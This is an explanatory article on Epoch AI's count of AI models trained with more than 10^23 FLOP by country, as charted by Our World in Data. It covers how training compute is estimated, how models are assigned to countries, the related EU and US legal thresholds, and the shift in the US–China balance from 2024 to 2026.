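# Number of large-scale AI systems trained above 10^23 FLOP, by country

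## What the 10^23 FLOP threshold measures

Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2025) charts the yearly running total of large AI models released by each country's companies, universities and research institutes. The research group Epoch AI collects the data, and Our World in Data sorts them into country totals. The United States and China are far ahead of every other country.

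A model counts as "large" only if its training took more than 10^23 floating point operations. A floating point operation, or FLOP, is one basic arithmetic step on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication, and 10^23 is a one followed by 23 zeros. The total over a whole training run is the model's training compute. Chip makers use nearly the same abbreviation for operations per second, but in Epoch AI's count it is always a total. The threshold measures only the compute used in training, so a mediocre model above it counts as much as an excellent one.

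The *Estimation* page of Epoch AI's database documentation sets out some rules for counting operations. An instruction that multiplies and adds in one step counts as two operations, and low-precision arithmetic counts the same as high-precision arithmetic. The total also includes the pretraining of any base model that the developer built on. A company that lightly adapts another company's very large model therefore has a total above the threshold, even though the other company, perhaps in another country, did nearly all of the arithmetic.

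### Two ways to estimate it

Some developers publish their training compute. Where they don't, Epoch AI works it out, and it prefers to count the operations directly if it has enough information. For a "dense" language model, the formula is short:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. "Dense" means that every parameter is used to process every token. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, or 4 FLOP. If the developer trains on the same text several times, its tokens are counted each time.

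For example, OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that it released in 2020, on 300 billion tokens. Its training compute is therefore about 6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, a little over three times the threshold.

For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, the formula counts only the parameters active on a given token. A model with a very large advertised size can therefore have fairly modest training compute.

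The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical top speed that a training run achieves. In large runs it is typically 30–50%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or the network. The hardware method's main weakness is that developers rarely publish this figure, so estimators usually have to assume it. Epoch AI's *Records* page lists its preferred measure of utilisation for only 63 of 3,731 models.

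The two methods agree well when a model is well documented. Epoch AI's worked example is Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. Meta reported 1,720,320 hours of chip time on Nvidia A100s. At a peak of about 312 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 40%, that comes to 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting operations from the model's 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The difference of about 9% is much smaller than the uncertainty in most of the database.

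The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of an unnamed image generator trained with 200,000 A100 chip-hours. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission estimates that this took about 10^23 FLOP. A thousand A100s would finish the same training in a little over eight days. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), the Epoch AI report that first published the count, estimates that a 10^23 FLOP run costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, based on cloud rental rates from December 2023 and typical utilisation of 30–50%.

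### How sharp the line is

The two smaller Llama 2 models fall on either side of the threshold, though they do not differ in kind. Training compute comes to 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP for the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.56 × 10^23 FLOP for the 13-billion-parameter model, each trained on 2 trillion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model would also have crossed the threshold if Meta had trained it on about a fifth more text, or roughly 2.4 trillion tokens.

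Nor does the line separate big models from small ones. The Commission's guidelines have an annex of worked estimates for unnamed models, and two of them come out in what looks like the wrong order:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Llama 2, 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | No |
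| Llama 2, 13B | 13 billion | 2 trillion | 1.56 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Llama 2, 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Commission's "Model A" | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | No |
| Commission's "Model C" | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | Yes |

Model C exceeds the threshold and Model A does not, even though Model C has less than a sixth of the parameters, because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text. GPT-3 has almost 300 times as many parameters as Model C but only about 2.4 times the training compute. It was the most compute-intensive model of 2020, according to an analysis cited in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, the paper for which Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) first built Epoch AI's dataset. Only a handful of the world's largest projects could reach the threshold in 2020, but models that are tiny by current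 standards now exceed it.

### How sure the estimates are

Epoch AI attaches a confidence label to each record. Since June 2024, as Epoch AI's *Changelog* notes, the labels have stood for 90% confidence intervals:

- **Confident:** the true value is probably within a factor of 3 of the estimate, in either direction.
- **Likely:** within a factor of 10.
- **Speculative:** within a factor of about 31.

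Each record's confidence label covers training compute, parameter count and dataset size together, and reflects whichever is least certain. A record can still be "Confident" if utilisation has to be guessed, since the usual range is narrow. It can lose that label if the chips' number format is unknown, because that alone may change the compute estimate fourfold. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example of a "Speculative" record, because the estimate relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run.

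When even less information is available, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It uses models with known training compute to fit a curve relating compute to performance on each benchmark, then reads off how much compute a model with the observed scores would probably have needed. This method is rougher because a developer with better data or methods can get the same scores with less compute.

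These intervals are wide compared with the gaps in the table above. For the whole interval to lie above 10^23, a "Confident" estimate has to be at least 3 × 10^23, a "Likely" one at least 10^24 and a "Speculative" one about 3.1 × 10^24. GPT-3 would only just meet the "Confident" minimum. Llama 2 13B would fall short of it, although the "Confident" interval is probably too wide for that model, since the formula needs only two numbers and Meta published both. Errors near the threshold should partly cancel out in a worldwide total in the hundreds, because some models are wrongly included and others wrongly excluded, but a single error can substantially change the count for a country with two or three models on the chart.

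### Large-scale, notable and frontier models

The large-scale models are one of three overlapping subsets that Epoch AI picks out of its database, and people easily confuse them. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines the large-scale subset by the fixed 10^23 line and nothing else. Frontier models are those in the top 10 by training compute when they came out, so the bar for that subset rises as training runs grow. (Epoch AI used to draw it at the top 5, and its Records page still does.)

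Notable models are a matter of importance rather than scale. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* page accepts any one of several grounds:

- more than 5,000 citations (Epoch AI's main data page puts this at 1,000);
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
- more than a million monthly users;
- the best performance of its time on a recognised task;
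- historical significance.

Staff can also add models at their discretion. A neural network from the 1950s can be notable even though it used almost no training compute, and an unremarkable language model from last year can be large-scale without being notable.

Any count depends heavily on which subset of models it includes. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models likely above 10^23 FLOP, of which only 156 were notable. So more than half of the models in a large-scale count are ones that Epoch AI doesn't regard as especially important. Including them is reasonable if the question is how many organisations in a country can carry out a training run of this size, but it makes the chart misleading as a ranking of who builds the best AI.

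### The number in law

Rahman and colleagues gave regulation as one reason for tracking models by training compute. The better-known legal thresholds are much higher than 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's data page describes 10^23 as a threshold that some regulatory frameworks use, but its legal meaning is narrower than that description suggests.

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to make companies report on their most powerful models, including their security measures and safety test results (Federal Register, 2023). Until the department set its own technical criteria, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, only for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA, because of concerns about biological weapons. An ordinary language model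 trained with 10^23 operations was therefore not covered.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending both of its reporting thresholds. The following month, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

The European Union uses 10^23 FLOP to help identify "general-purpose" AI models, including ordinary language models. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act defines these models only in words, as ones that show "significant generality" and can do a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a first indication that a model is general-purpose is that its training compute is above 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or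 images or video from text. The Commission chose that figure because it is typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data, and the Act mentions a billion parameters as a sign of generality.

The Commission's working paper had proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP rather than 10^23, according to a comparison in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) by the law firm Orrick. The Commission explains in a footnote that academic groups and non-profits had trained several of its original reference models purely for research, and that it no longer thought these models representative of what the law should cover.

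The Commission and Epoch AI both use a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, but their tests don't select the same models. Epoch AI would count a chess program, a weather model or a speech transcriber trained with 10^24 FLOP as large-scale, while the Commission lists all three as examples of models that are not general-purpose. The first two models that Rahman and colleagues found above the threshold, DeepMind's Go-playing programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, would also fail the Commission's test. The Commission can still consider an unusually versatile model general-purpose if it was trained with less than 10^23 FLOP. It calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and says it may switch to another criterion later.

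The Act itself sets the EU's higher threshold. Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must also evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep it secure against cyberattack. Under the guidelines, providers count only operations that directly update the model's parameters toward the 10^23 threshold, but for 10^25 they must generally include all compute that contributed to the model's abilities, such as that used to generate private synthetic training data. The guidelines allow estimates to be off by up to 30%, a far tighter margin than Epoch AI's factor of 3, though providers can work from their own records.

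These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later, and Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the Commission had announced it would start doing so then. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, shows the rest of the law taking effect by August 2028. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act this July, mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems, banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, and cut paperwork for smaller firms. The 10^23 threshold still has less legal force than the 10^25 one because the guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission has said that it will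 base its enforcement on the guidelines.

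## The first count, April 2024

Epoch AI published its first count of models above 10^23 FLOP on 5 April 2024. Rahman and colleagues found 81 large-scale models, more than half of them American. They also listed 86 models that might have exceeded the threshold but whose developers had published too little for an estimate. (The report's original title was *Tracking Compute-Intensive AI Models*, and Our World in Data still cites it that way.)

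### The search

Much of the search relied on leaderboards, because developers routinely test new models on public benchmarks and the models with the most training compute tend to score best. Rahman and colleagues checked the top model on every benchmark with more than 100 submitted results on Papers With Code, a website that collected machine learning papers and their code. They also estimated the training compute of every model on the site with at least 1 billion parameters, using the accompanying papers. Another leaderboard and a table of known models came from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models.

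The researchers also searched Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They used its programming interface to find models with at least 1 billion parameters and more than 100 downloads. On Chatbot Arena, people chat with two language models at once and vote for the better one. The researchers took every model there that was probably trained with at least 10^23 FLOP.

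The cut-off of 1 billion parameters was safe at the time, because a dense model of that size needs about 17 trillion training tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP. Even Llama 3, which Meta released two weeks after the report, was trained on only 15 trillion, according to *Compute-intensive models*, Epoch AI's database table as it stood in March 2025. The cut-off would be less safe now. The European Commission's "Model C" is above the threshold but has only 0.6 billion parameters, so the filters on both sites would miss it.

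To find models that English-language media had missed, the researchers searched the web in 15 other languages: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Hebrew, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Persian, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Turkish and Urdu. They used each language's most popular search engine, which was Baidu for Chinese, Yandex for Russian, Naver for Korean and Google for the rest. They looked at the top 100 results from 2020 onwards for each of three to six AI keywords, or 300 to 600 results per language.

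The researchers did extra searches for models from China. They translated terms such as "chatbot", "trillion parameter" and "large AI model" into Chinese with Google Translate, noted every AI model mentioned in the first 100 Baidu results, and checked whether each had used enough compute. They also searched SuperCLUE and OpenCompass, two leaderboards for performance in Chinese, for models missing from Epoch AI's database.

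Epoch AI's staff also went through blog posts and press releases from Anthropic, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, though less systematically. They added models they came across in newsletters and online as well.

Rahman and colleagues don't say how many models each route contributed, but they do say which routes were useful. Searches of the academic literature found nothing that the other routes had missed. The Baidu searches were among the most productive and found many large-scale models that the team hadn't known about, so a search in English alone would have made the American lead look larger than it was. The team didn't search dedicated leaderboards for the other 14 languages, so the counts for smaller countries may be less complete than China's, although one Finnish model made the list without any search in Finnish.

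The researchers were unsure whether some commercial products belonged in the count. Salesforce's EinsteinGPT might have been running on an OpenAI model. ByteDance's Tako chatbot almost certainly wasn't running on GPT-4, but the researchers couldn't tell how much compute or data had gone into it. They could rule out the writing services YouChat and Rytr, which relied on OpenAI's GPT models. A laboratory might also train a large model and never announce it, and they had no estimate of how often that happened.

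### Models by country

| Developer's country | Models | Share of the 81 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 43 | 53.1% |
| China | 19 | 23.5% |
| United Kingdom | 6 | 7.4% |
| Other single countries | 10 | 12.3% |
| Multinational (developers from more than one country) | 3 | 3.7% |

The United States had more than twice as many models as China, and the two together had just over three-quarters of the total. The United Arab Emirates and France had two models each. Israel, South Korea, Russia, Germany, Japan and Finland had one each.

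That makes 11 countries, but the report's subtitle gives 18. The other seven could only come from the three multinational models. Google DeepMind, which Epoch AI treats as American and British, developed two of those, so the third, a collaboration, would have to account for all seven.

DeepMind built all six British models. Epoch AI counted DeepMind as British until the company merged with Google's AI division in April 2023, and as multinational after that, so the company's later models did not add to Britain's total. Britain still had six models in October 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), an online guide to the data.

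Companies alone built 71 of the 81 models, or 88%. Universities built two on their own and another six with companies, and government institutions built the remaining two. Google, Meta, DeepMind, Hugging Face and OpenAI had the most models. Of the 81 models, 69 were language models and five more handled both text and images. The other seven were trained on other kinds of data, such as audio, images or games.

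Of the 81 models, 38 (47%) were open-weight, and Chinese organisations developed 12 of these. 63% of China's large-scale models were open-weight, compared with 42% of the rest. The Chinese ones were all language models trained on English and Chinese text, mostly for use as chatbots. They came from established companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, from start-ups such as DeepSeek and Baichuan, and from Tsinghua University.

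Of the 38 open-weight models above the threshold, 86% had used between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. Meta's OPT-175B, from May 2022, was the first to cross it. The largest was Falcon-180B, one of two Emirati models, from the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research institute in the United Arab Emirates. It had used 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. A count of models by country does not reflect these differences in size.

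### The 86 unconfirmed models

Some of the best-known models of early 2024 were missing from the 81, including Anthropic's Claude 3 and OpenAI's video generator Sora, because Epoch AI had no estimate of their training compute. Rahman and colleagues put models like these in a separate table. They began with every model in Epoch AI's database that dated from 2022 or later and had unknown training compute, then removed:

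- models with fewer than 3 billion parameters;
- models with fewer than 10 billion training data points (for a language model, roughly words or tokens);
- models that developers had fine-tuned, or adapted, from existing ones;
- models that still looked too small on inspection, for example because of their training hardware or limited abilities.

The researchers based the two numerical limits on models with known training compute, and both look reasonable for the time. A dense model with 3 billion parameters would need about 5.6 trillion training tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP, and one trained on a single pass through 10 billion tokens would need about 1.7 trillion parameters.

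The unconfirmed list was longer than the confirmed one partly because a model only had to be plausibly above the threshold to be included. The other reason was commercial secrecy. Runway, for example, had not published details of the training data or hardware for its video generator Gen-2. Robotics developers often gathered their own private data, which also made their models' training compute hard to estimate. So image generation, video generation and robotics made up a larger share of this list than of the confirmed one.

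The unconfirmed list would have been even longer under the rules for confirmed models, which allowed models from before 2022 and adaptations of other models. The March 2025 version of *Compute-intensive models* includes an extreme example, Guanaco-65B, which researchers at the University of Washington made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA-65B for 24 hours on a single chip. The fine-tuning took about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly one part in 70,000 of the 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP the table gives for the model. Guanaco-65B counts as a large-scale model from an American university, but the unconfirmed list would have excluded a similar adaptation of a model with unknown training compute.

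Some of the 86 may have been below the threshold. The report doesn't break them down by country, so they can't be added to the table above. Including them moved Anthropic and Alibaba up the ranking of developers but otherwise changed it little.

By October 2024, Epoch AI's list of confirmed models had become longer than its list of unconfirmed ones, with 127 models against 94. Epoch AI had also become more confident about the unconfirmed models, describing them as "likely" to exceed 10^23 FLOP. In April, Rahman and colleagues had written only that these models could.

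### Growth since 2017

The count begins in 2017 with DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, each of which used more than ten times as much training compute as any earlier model. Our World in Data's *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year* (2025) goes back far enough to include them, but the chart by country now starts in 2019. Rahman and colleagues found no other game-playing models above the threshold, and no models of any kind above it from 2018 or 2019.

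The report gives two conflicting counts for 2020. In the summary, Rahman and colleagues write that 11 models exceeded 10^23 FLOP that year. In the main text, they write that only two did, and the only ones they name are Google's chatbot Meena and OpenAI's GPT-3.

The data support a count of two models for 2020, or perhaps three. In October 2024, Epoch AI gave totals of two models in 2017, five by 2020 and 32 by 2022. These must be running totals, because the last figure in the series, 127, and the 94 unconfirmed models add up to the 221 models in the whole database. Subtracting the two AlphaGo models from the five leaves three for 2020, but Epoch AI may have added one of those after the April report.

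The report's other yearly figures also make 11 unlikely. Rahman and colleagues count 21 models from 2022 and 42 from 2023, which leaves 18 for all other years, including the two from 2017. If 11 were from 2020, only five would remain for 2021 and the first three months of 2024 combined. Yet *Compute-intensive models* lists five from 2021 that each used more than 6 × 10^23 FLOP, well above the threshold: Google's FLAN 137B, LG's EXAONE 1.0, Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG, Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan and DeepMind's Gopher. It also lists more than five from early 2024, though these are weaker evidence because Epoch AI could have added some of them later.

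The 11 may be a running total labeled with the wrong year. Epoch AI counted 32 models through the end of 2022, 21 of them from that year, which leaves 11 through the end of 2021.

The yearly number of models rose about tenfold from two in 2020 to 2022, then doubled in 2023. This growth was much steeper than the summary suggests. Rahman and colleagues expected the largest training runs to keep growing, and wrote that the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP in 2024 if training compute continued to increase fourfold a year. Grok-3 did so in February 2025, about seven weeks after the end of 2024. Rahman and colleagues also warned that regulators who wanted to monitor only the most advanced models might have to keep raising their thresholds.

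To keep the count current, the researchers set up an automated search of AI news in the same 15 languages. It covered five languages a month, completing all 15 every three months. Epoch AI now searches automatically for new models every week, and its staff add others by hand.

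## The count by country on Our World in Data, 2025 to 2026

The count rose from 81 models in April 2024 to 527 by 30 August 2026, and China's share rose from 23.5% to 38.5% (203 models). The 2026 figures come from Our World in Data's *data-diff* (2026), an automatic comparison of two versions of the data behind its chart. Chinese developers have released many models since the first count, but Epoch AI has also found many older ones, and the rules for assigning models to countries affect the comparison too.

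### From Epoch AI's file to the chart

Epoch AI publishes its large-scale models as a spreadsheet with one row per model. Our World in Data saves a copy, converts it to a common format and standardises the country names. It then counts the models each country released each year, adds the counts into running totals and publishes the chart.

Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025) is set to update every 31 days, but the actual gaps vary. Our World in Data refreshed the data at least six times in 2026, on 4 January, 13 May, 11 June, 19 August, 30 August and 4 September. The chart page still gives 12 March 2025 as the last update date, probably because automatic updates overwrite the data without changing the version date, as Our World in Data explains in its technical documentation. The "retrieved on" date further down the page is the right one to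 cite when quoting a figure.

The update of 30 August added one model, LongCat-2.0, a language model from China. That raised China's total from 202 to 203 and the world total from 526 to 527. LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters, and its developer trained it on 35 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the training took about 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold.

LongCat-2.0 came out on 29 June, so it took between seven and nine weeks to reach the chart. Epoch AI aims to add major models within two weeks and adds others later, in periodic reviews, so the latest months are usually incomplete. Because the chart dates each model by its release, a late discovery can raise the totals for years long past.

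### Which country gets a model

Epoch AI has its own chart of large-scale models by country, on which each model appears once. A model goes under its developers' country if they are all in the same one, and under "Multinational" if they are not. A company with staff in several countries is counted in the country where it has its headquarters. Epoch AI warns that this may understate the contribution of countries that haven't produced many large models of their own.

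Our World in Data describes its rule for assigning models to countries in two ways that aren't quite consistent. The short description under the chart refers to the location of the "primary organization" that a model's authors belong to, which suggests one country per model. In a longer note on the same page, Our World in Data explains that a model can have authors at several institutions and so add to the count for several countries. But the data also include a "Multinational" entry, which seems unnecessary if the model is already counted for every participating country.

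The structure of the source file probably explains this. In Epoch AI's database, the country field can list several countries for one model. It can also contain the label "Multinational", which marks organisations associated with more than one country. Our World in Data appears to count a model once under each label in that field. If so, the longer note is the accurate one, and "Multinational" is another label taken from the database.

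The number of countries fits this reading. The subtitle of the April 2024 report gave 18 countries, but in January 2026 the chart had entries for only 17 countries and territories. So at least one country that had helped build a large-scale model had no entry of its own, presumably because Epoch AI had labelled that model only as "Multinational".

Gemini Ultra, a language model from Google DeepMind, is a useful test case because Epoch AI treats the company as both American and British. This is what the model would add to each total:

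| Rule | United States | United Kingdom | Multinational | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's chart, as a cross-border model | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Epoch AI's headquarters rule, taken literally | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Our World in Data, if the file lists both countries | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Our World in Data, if the file also has the "Multinational" label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The world total is the same in every row. Our World in Data calculates it separately, and on 30 August it matched the 527 individual models in the list. The national figures can add up to more than that, so it is a mistake to sum them, or to subtract China's 203 from 527 and treat the remainder as models without Chinese involvement that divide neatly among other countries.

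### The United States and China

Epoch AI still introduces its country chart by stating that over half of known large-scale models come from the United States and a quarter from China. It counts 45 models from the European Union and 42 from the United Kingdom. In October 2024, Epoch AI gave the same shares but counted 14 models from the European Union and six from the United Kingdom. It has since updated the counts but not the shares. The data on the current page run to early September 2025.

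"A quarter" was about right for China in 2024 but is now far too low. The American share needs more work to check, because the table under Epoch AI's chart is easy to misread. The chart stacks the countries on top of one another, and the table gives the height of each boundary. The last American entry, 320, is really China and the United States combined, and the last British entry, 453, is the whole world. Subtracting each boundary from the next gives the approximate size of each group (Epoch AI smooths the lines slightly):

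| Group | Models by early September 2025 | Share | Share in April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 169 | 37% | 23.5% |
| United States | 151 | 33% | 53.1% |
| Multinational | 63 | 14% | 3.7% |
| United Kingdom | 9 | 2% | 7.4% |
| Other single countries | 61 | 13% | 12.3% |
| World | 453 | | |

"Over half" is also out of date. Even if American developers had worked on every multinational model, the United States would have contributed to only 214 of the 453 models, or 47%.

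Under Epoch AI's counting rule, China had overtaken the United States by about 18 models. That lead depends on leaving out collaborations, which were more than numerous enough to reverse it. Together the two countries had 71% of the models, somewhat less than in April 2024, mainly because the multinational group had grown so much.

Much of the change since the first count comes from new information about models that had already been released. Rahman and colleagues counted 81 models in April 2024, 19 of them Chinese. By September 2025, Epoch AI's data contained about 204 models released by April 2024, about 65 of them Chinese. China's share of the models from that period had therefore risen from 23.5% to about 32%. The first count had left out more than two-thirds of these Chinese models, despite the additional searches in Chinese. Some of them may have been on the unconfirmed list until Epoch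 AI could estimate their training compute.

Over the same period, the multinational group grew from three models to about 34, while the whole list grew only two and a half times. Newly discovered models could explain some of that increase. Epoch AI probably also relabelled some developers it had once treated as American, which would help explain the steep fall in the American share.

New releases also moved the balance toward China. Of the roughly 249 models released between the first count and September 2025, about 104, or 42%, were Chinese. Here are the additions by year of release, with the first three rows from Epoch AI's table and the last from Our World in Data:

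| Year of release | All models | Chinese models | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 119 | 45 | 38% |
| 2024 | 166 | 58 | 35% |
| 2025, to early September | 124 | 62 | 50% |
| 2026, to 30 August | 31 | 10 | 32% |

China's best year was 2025, when it released about half of the new models. Its share of the running total then fell from 38.9% for models released by the end of 2025 to 38.5% in August 2026, but I wouldn't conclude much from a year with 31 models.

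The year's figures are incomplete, and many new models are left out of the count because Epoch AI has no compute estimate for them. Our World in Data added three models to its broader AI dataset on 30 August, and only LongCat-2.0 had a compute estimate.

### Britain and Google DeepMind

Britain's count rose sevenfold, from six models to 42, mostly because of a change in which countries get credit for a model. Over the same period, the European Union's count roughly tripled, about in line with the whole list, which went from 127 models to 453. Epoch AI's chart shows only about nine models that are British alone. The other 33 or so must be shared with another country, so Epoch AI's written figure for Britain includes collaborations that its chart puts under "Multinational".

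Google DeepMind probably accounts for most of them. In the first count, DeepMind's models stopped adding to Britain's total after it merged with Google Brain, an American research group, in April 2023. If a count credits every country that Epoch AI's file lists for a model, each DeepMind model since the merger adds one to both Britain's and the United States' totals.

Epoch AI doesn't seem to apply its headquarters rule to Google DeepMind. The company is headquartered in London, so the rule would make all its models British. But the purely British group grew by only about three models between the start of 2024 and September 2025, a period in which Google DeepMind released a series of Gemini models.

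Epoch AI also lists Google, Google Brain and Google DeepMind as three separate organisations, so whether a model counts towards Britain's total can depend on which of these names its developers put on the announcement.

If most of Britain's 33 shared models are Google DeepMind's, crediting them to the United States as well would raise its September 2025 total from 151 to roughly 180, ahead of China's 169. Counting China's own collaborations would narrow the gap. The United States therefore probably still led under Our World in Data's rule at that point, while China led under Epoch AI's.

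### Changes to the years and countries covered

The chart used to begin in 2017. The investment firm BOND reproduced that version in *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), using data from May 2025. By 23 September, the data behind Our World in Data's chart started in 2019, though it was still titled *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2017*. Our World in Data had corrected the title by May 2026.

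Our World in Data doesn't explain the change, but the most likely reason is that the only two models from 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, dropped out of the source file. In August 2026, the list of individual models and the running total from 2019 both came to 527. If the list still included the AlphaGo models, the total should have been two lower, unless Our World in Data had carried them over into 2019. Epoch AI's country chart also begins with a single model, from late October 2019. Epoch AI may have lowered its compute estimates for the AlphaGo programs. This explanation is tentative, because Our World in Data's separate chart of yearly releases goes back to 2017. Removing the two models would lower Britain's count by two and leave the American and Chinese totals unchanged.

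Hong Kong has its own entry, so China's 203 models don't include those that only Hong Kong institutions developed. BOND notes in a footnote to its version of the chart that Hong Kong is a special administrative region of China, not an independent country. Adding the totals for China and Hong Kong could count a joint project twice.

Our World in Data's list also grew from 17 countries and territories in January 2026 to 20 by 11 June, with the addition of Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine. It was the same in August. Adaptations of foreign models count too, so developers in those three countries may not have carried out a training run above 10^23 FLOP themselves.

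## What the count misses as developers disclose less

Epoch AI can count a model as large-scale only if it can estimate the model's training compute. In late November 2026, it had figures for 1,429 of the 3,731 models in its database, or 38%. Some of the other 2,302 are far too old or small to have come near 10^23 FLOP. Others are recent models from leading companies that have stopped publishing training details.

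It is hard to say how many large models the count misses. Epoch AI flags 521 models in the database that reached or may have reached 10^23 FLOP. If the flag covered every plausible candidate, that number should be higher than the count itself, but Our World in Data's count was already 527 in August.

### Who still publishes training details

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most compute-intensive models, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Without those details, Epoch AI can't use either of its main estimation methods directly. Elon Musk's xAI has been somewhat more open, and for Grok-2 and Grok-3 Epoch AI could work from the training time, the available hardware and public statements by the company and Musk.

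Training compute is much easier to estimate for open-weight models. Anyone who downloads one can count its parameters, so Epoch AI usually needs only one other figure, the number of training tokens, which many developers publish. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, includes such estimates for 13 open-weight models from Alibaba, Meta, IBM and others.

European law has given some developers another reason to publish training compute figures. *Thomson* (2026), a paper about two new language models, uses the European Commission's methods to estimate their training compute at 4.6 × 10^23 and 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Both figures are above Epoch AI's threshold, but the developers use them to show that the models are far below 10^25 FLOP, where the EU's stricter rules begin. A company whose model is above 10^25 FLOP doesn't have this reason to publish.

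A separate Our World in Data chart, *Notable AI models*, can now show whether each model's developer reported its training compute or Epoch AI estimated it. The chart has no value for models with neither a reported nor an estimated figure.

### Estimating without disclosure

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. It based many of the estimates on partial information. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it used benchmark scores and a remark by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that training had cost "a few $10M's". For Mistral Large, it combined the known cost of training with a French cloud provider's prices. Inflection AI had said only that Inflection-2.5 used 40% as much compute as GPT-4, so Epoch AI started from its own estimate for GPT-4.

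Epoch AI tested its benchmark method on models whose training compute it already knew, estimating each model's compute from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times too high.

Errors of this size hardly matter for a count that starts at 10^23. If an estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP were five times too high, the model would still be 60 times above the threshold. The larger problem is models with no figure at all, and eight of the 33 had none:

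- **OpenAI:** GPT-4.1, o1, o3 and the video generator Sora.
- **Google DeepMind:** Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the video generators Veo 2 and Veo 3.

The benchmark method didn't suit these models. Reasoning models such as o1 and o3 do extra computation while answering a question. That raises their scores without extra training, so the usual relation between scores and training compute may not hold. Video generators have no standard benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Pro was newer than the models Epoch AI had used to fit its curves, and because training methods keep improving, its scores would have made its compute look too high.

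Epoch AI inferred from the models' quality and their developers' resources that all eight were trained above 10^25 FLOP. But the count by country relies on numerical estimates, so a model can be on the list above 10^25 but missing from the count above 10^23.

### Which countries lose models

Secrecy mostly lowers the American total. All eight models without a figure came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Epoch AI rated its estimates "high-precision" for three of the four Chinese models on the list, but for only six of the 26 American ones (counting Google DeepMind as American).

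The companies that disclose least also release a large share of America's best-known models. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable American models in 2025. OpenAI released 19 notable models that year, Google 12 and Anthropic seven, for a total of 38. Epoch AI will have compute estimates for some of these. But OpenAI and Anthropic released 26 between them, and leaving out most of those 26 could decide which country is ahead, since China led the United States by about 18 models in September 2025 under Epoch AI's counting rule.

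The missing models are also likely to be among the strongest. In October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model on its index of cybersecurity skills was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier.

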